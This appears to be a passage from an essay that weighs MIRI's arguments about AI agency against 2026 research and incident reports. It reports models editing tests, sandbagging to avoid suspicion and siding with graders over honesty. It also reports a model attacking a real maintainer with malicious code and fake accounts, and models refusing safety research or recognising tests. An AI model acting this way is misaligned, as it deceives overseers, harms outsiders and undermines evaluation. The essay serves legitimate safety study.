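There is plenty of evidence for implication 2. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the automatic tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The paper also describes a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

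Layzell's circuits became radios without representing anything about the person testing them. Anthropic's model reasoned about who might check its work, which is closer to the deception MIRI feared. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also predicted that systems would exploit their scoring, and it proposed dealing with the problem by experiment. So this kind of cheating supports a premise that both sides held.

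### Doing what the grader wants

Implication 3 is harder to test, because a model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the score rewards helping. The researchers in the warehouse example separated parcels from scans by inventing a situation where the two differed. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the model's beliefs instead.

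Researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

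Documents about the grader alone would not settle this, because a helpful model might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Telling the model what the grader rewards would not work well either. When the researchers tried something similar with GPT-5.5, it treated the choice as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

Let *f* be a feature of the code, G the grader and D the other party. The measure is

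Δ_f = logit R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − logit R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*),

where R is the share of answers with the feature and logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Using logits avoids a problem with plain percentages, which have little room to move when nearly all the answers already have the feature.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. For each snapshot, they trained 36 altered copies, covering three style features, six pairs of parties and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew between the first and last snapshots, whether it was paired with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In pairs without the grader, the gap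 between the parties changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two preferences were swapped.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
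|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model to aim for a high score. It also shows why more training might not help, because a model that correctly guesses what a strict grader wants leaves training nothing to correct. But the evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and these snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI released. As a side effect, both sets of documents reduced broken promises in the early snapshot to well below their original level, perhaps because the documents mentioned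 honesty so often.

The result is a mild case of what Soares and Fallenstein worried about in 2014, agents that pursue the reward signal itself. It fits less well with Taylor's fourth step, that the learned goal would be in some sense random. The grader's approval is about the least random goal a model could have learned, and Højmark and colleagues guessed in advance that training would favour it. If learned goals are this predictable, people may be able to anticipate them without a theory of agency.

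### A theory that followed practice

Researchers have also studied why training might have this effect. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning should favour reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out rare.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a system trains on 10,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that works for only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 episodes, while working out what the grader wants can earn it in all 10,000. With 1,000 kinds of task, each narrow habit can earn reward in only 10 episodes, but the general strategy can still earn it in all 10,000.

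Reinforcement learning was widely used well before anyone built this toy model, so the theory followed the practice, which LeCun considered the normal order. The theory describes what training selects and draws little on MIRI's problems about logic and decisions.

Some theory did come years before the models it might apply to. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, with MIRI's support, that varied tasks favour general search over fixed rules. The theory was rough, and its prediction was about search rather than reward-seeking, but their paper is a better precedent for useful early theory than anything in the original agenda.

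### An attack on a stranger

The most alarming evidence about released models comes from *Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the model had access to the real internet. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026.

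AISI reported no harm from the attack and had switched off some safety filters for the test. Even so, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulator. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

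With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be a bot because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning got tasks finished, but they had little information about the training and call their evidence indirect.

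In 2021 Yudkowsky predicted that an AI's skill at reaching goals would carry over to new situations but its willingness to accept correction would not. Mythos 5's behavior partly matched this prediction. Its hacking skill worked on a target nobody had intended, and its stated respect for other people's property did not stop it. But the explicit instruction stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so it had some willingness to accept correction, though it was weak.

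### Better models, or better at spotting tests?

The same study included 100 varied scenarios, also simulated, in which a model could attack somebody outside its task. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, with each company's models listed roughly from oldest to newest.

| OpenAI model | Attacks | Anthropic model | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
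| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| | | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The OpenAI column seems to support implication 4. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have overcome them. This is Yudkowsky's old point that a system can behave well because it lacks the options to behave badly. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

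In the Anthropic column, the rate rises steeply and then falls almost to zero. If better training caused the fall, Anthropic largely repaired a serious fault within months without a theory of agency, as critics of MIRI would expect. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about the explanation.

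The difference greatly affects what we can conclude from Opus 5.5's observed rate of zero, which comes from 300 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the true rate in such scenarios is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. But if the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and would always behave well in those, only 30 runs would be evidence about its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, and the upper limit for that behaviour would be 10%.

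None of this tests implication 4 cleanly, because the models differ in both capability and training. A clean test would apply one fix to a series of increasingly capable models. On the present evidence, greater capability made results worse for a while, and then something improved them. The worsening fits MIRI's view easily, but the improvement is hard to reconcile with it unless the newer models were mostly recognising that they were being tested.

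### How unreliable is unreliable?

Implication 5 is true of 2026, but the size of the problem differs between datasets. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million internal transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found only four cases, or about one per 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed, in which a model had broken into somebody else's system. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had accidentally connected to the internet.

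Both rates could be accurate, because in most transcripts the model has no reason to attack anyone. A low rate in ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a hard task when the permitted routes are blocked. Searches can also miss cases, as Anthropic's earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an imagined AI company. They confirmed no attempts at sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with the research. They cautioned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of succeeding, and that their method might miss this.

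The dispute is over the word "stay" in the implication. Anthropic's newer models improved on Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did harmful things at "concerning rates" in a simulated copy of one of its own incidents. A critic can fairly say that engineers have had only a few years and are making progress, and someone at MIRI can reply that they might have only a few years left. Neither answer shows whether the failures come from the lack of a theory, since haste or weak security might also explain them.

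### Did language models solve half the problem?

People also disagree about what the good behaviour of chatbots shows about the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's leaders more optimistic. He accepted that they had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. But he thought they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. By 2023 people could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a sensible judgement in plain English.

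Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. Elsewhere, he granted that GPT-4's good conduct does not show that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align, but he considered it significant evidence.

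Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed the distinction between what an AI can predict and what it prefers. He had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. He thought the difficult part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. He compared GPT-4's understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might help if somebody could build the machine, but a lack of good bearings is not what prevents it from working.

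Soares recalled predicting, around the end of 2021, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. Someone pointed out that GPT-3 was a year old by then, so he might have revised his expectations because of it before he made the prediction.

The dated documents partly support each side. In the 2017 version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein proposed that AI should learn people's intentions from data, and GPT-4 learned a good deal that way, apparently sooner than MIRI expected. Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such language ability so early. But Soares and Fallenstein also warned in the same passage that an AI able to work out what people intend must "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue" it. Barnett's evidence therefore makes one part of value specification look easier but has little bearing on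 HRAD.

Another participant objected that a better model of the world could make human values easier to specify without making them more likely relative to a rival goal. Suppose that training favours simpler goals, and that each extra bit needed to pick out a goal halves its chance. In a crude model of the world, human values might take 1,000 bits to pick out and a rival goal 990. In a much better model, they might take 30 and 20. Human values are then far easier to specify, but the rival is still about 1,000 times as likely. The objection therefore depends on whether better understanding reduces the difference in bits between the two goals, which nobody has measured.

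In AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack, the model could say that an attack would harm a real person and then attack, which is the gap between knowing and caring that Yudkowsky described. Barnett's point still has a practical use, because a developer could ask a separate copy of the model whether each action would harm a real person before allowing it. This check would have stopped the attack in the replays with many added facts. It might have failed in the original incident, when the model was inclined to answer that the maintainer was simulated.

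### Ice cream again

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disputed the comparison with evolution in 2023. He argued that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards. It could not adjust a person's values directly, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for it to reward. Gradient descent, he argued, acts directly on an AI's thinking, and the AI will have a concept of human values while it is training. He said people like ice cream because eating it triggers rewards for sugar and fat, and concluded that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions, though he admitted this is not easy.

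Højmark and colleagues' results support part of this. The late snapshot of o3 did what it believed would earn reward, much as Pope's account of ice cream suggests. But Pope's remedy would not be enough for such a model. If the grader never rewarded a bad action, the model would behave well in training, but it might still be seeking the grader's approval, and it could stop behaving well when the grader was absent or easy to fool.

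Pope also made a forecast that is nearly the reverse of implication 4. He expected advances in capability to be compatible with existing alignment techniques, or at worst to create ordinary engineering problems. Three years later, developers were still using recognisable descendants of those techniques, which worked well enough for products that people use every day. Mythos 5 was a larger problem than "ordinary engineering" suggests, but it may turn out to have been an ordinary engineering problem if Anthropic's later models are as good as they look.

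Yudkowsky and Soares restated their side for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that such systems will not end up wanting what their training aimed at. One example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave to o1, a predecessor of o3. The testers had made a mistake that kept the target computer from starting, so o1 found a way into the surrounding test system and started the target itself. Yudkowsky and Soares took this as a sign that training on hard problems teaches a system to persist. In July 2026, Mythos 5 did something similar that harmed a stranger.

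They also hold that the end point of AI development is easier to predict than the path to it, so polite chatbots don't count against their argument. But if their view makes good and bad behaviour in 2026 about equally likely, neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5.5 is much evidence for or against it. If they count the attack as evidence for their view, they must also become somewhat less confident in it when later models behave better.

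### Coffee and fluxions

The new evidence has not ended the argument about agent foundations. In one recent defence, set in 1666, a man named Isaac fears that something he calls "fluxions" will endanger England. His examples include coffee, which cools quickly while it is hot, and a swinging pendulum. Other scholars study coffee, but Isaac declines because it may be an unrepresentative kind of fluxion. He would rather gamble on a general theory, even though he expects to fail. On this view, telling him to base his theory on coffee does not help, because he does not yet know what the dangerous fluxions have in common with it.

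The story explains why experiments on current models might not persuade someone, but it doesn't establish that the general theory exists, and in some versions of Isaac's world it doesn't. The real Isaac Newton did study how hot things cool, and he published a law of cooling in 1701. Coffee loses heat at a rate that depends on how much hotter it is than the room, which makes it a standard first example in courses on differential equations, so Isaac would have lost little by studying it. Today's models may or may not be as typical of the systems MIRI fears, and the only way to find out in advance is to study them and see which findings persist as capability grows.

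### Superhuman agents

Implication 6 is still untested. As of 2026, AI systems outdo people at some tasks, but their developers can still stop them, retrain them and read much of their reasoning. MIRI's claim is about agents for which none of these measures would be a reliable safeguard.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a case for trust that doesn't rely on a theory of agency. It concludes that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present across situations and has gone unnoticed. It gives four main grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of how Anthropic trained these models, and assessments of the models' alignment. Each ground alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well the grounds combine.

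If the four grounds were independent and each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. The reduction would be much smaller if one undetected ability, such as recognising tests, could undermine several grounds at once. The report's listed limitations include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The second possibility is close to the phase shift that Soares predicted in 2021.

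If a superhuman agent caused a catastrophe, that would settle the question, but too late. If such an agent behaved well for years, that would be strong evidence against MIRI's argument, though not conclusive if the agent could have been waiting for a better opportunity. Until then, the most informative evidence is how differently models behave when they suspect a test. If that difference shrank from one generation to the next while the models grew more capable, implication 4 would be failing, and implication 6 would lose much of its support. AISI's October study could not measure the difference for the newest models because they suspected a test too often.
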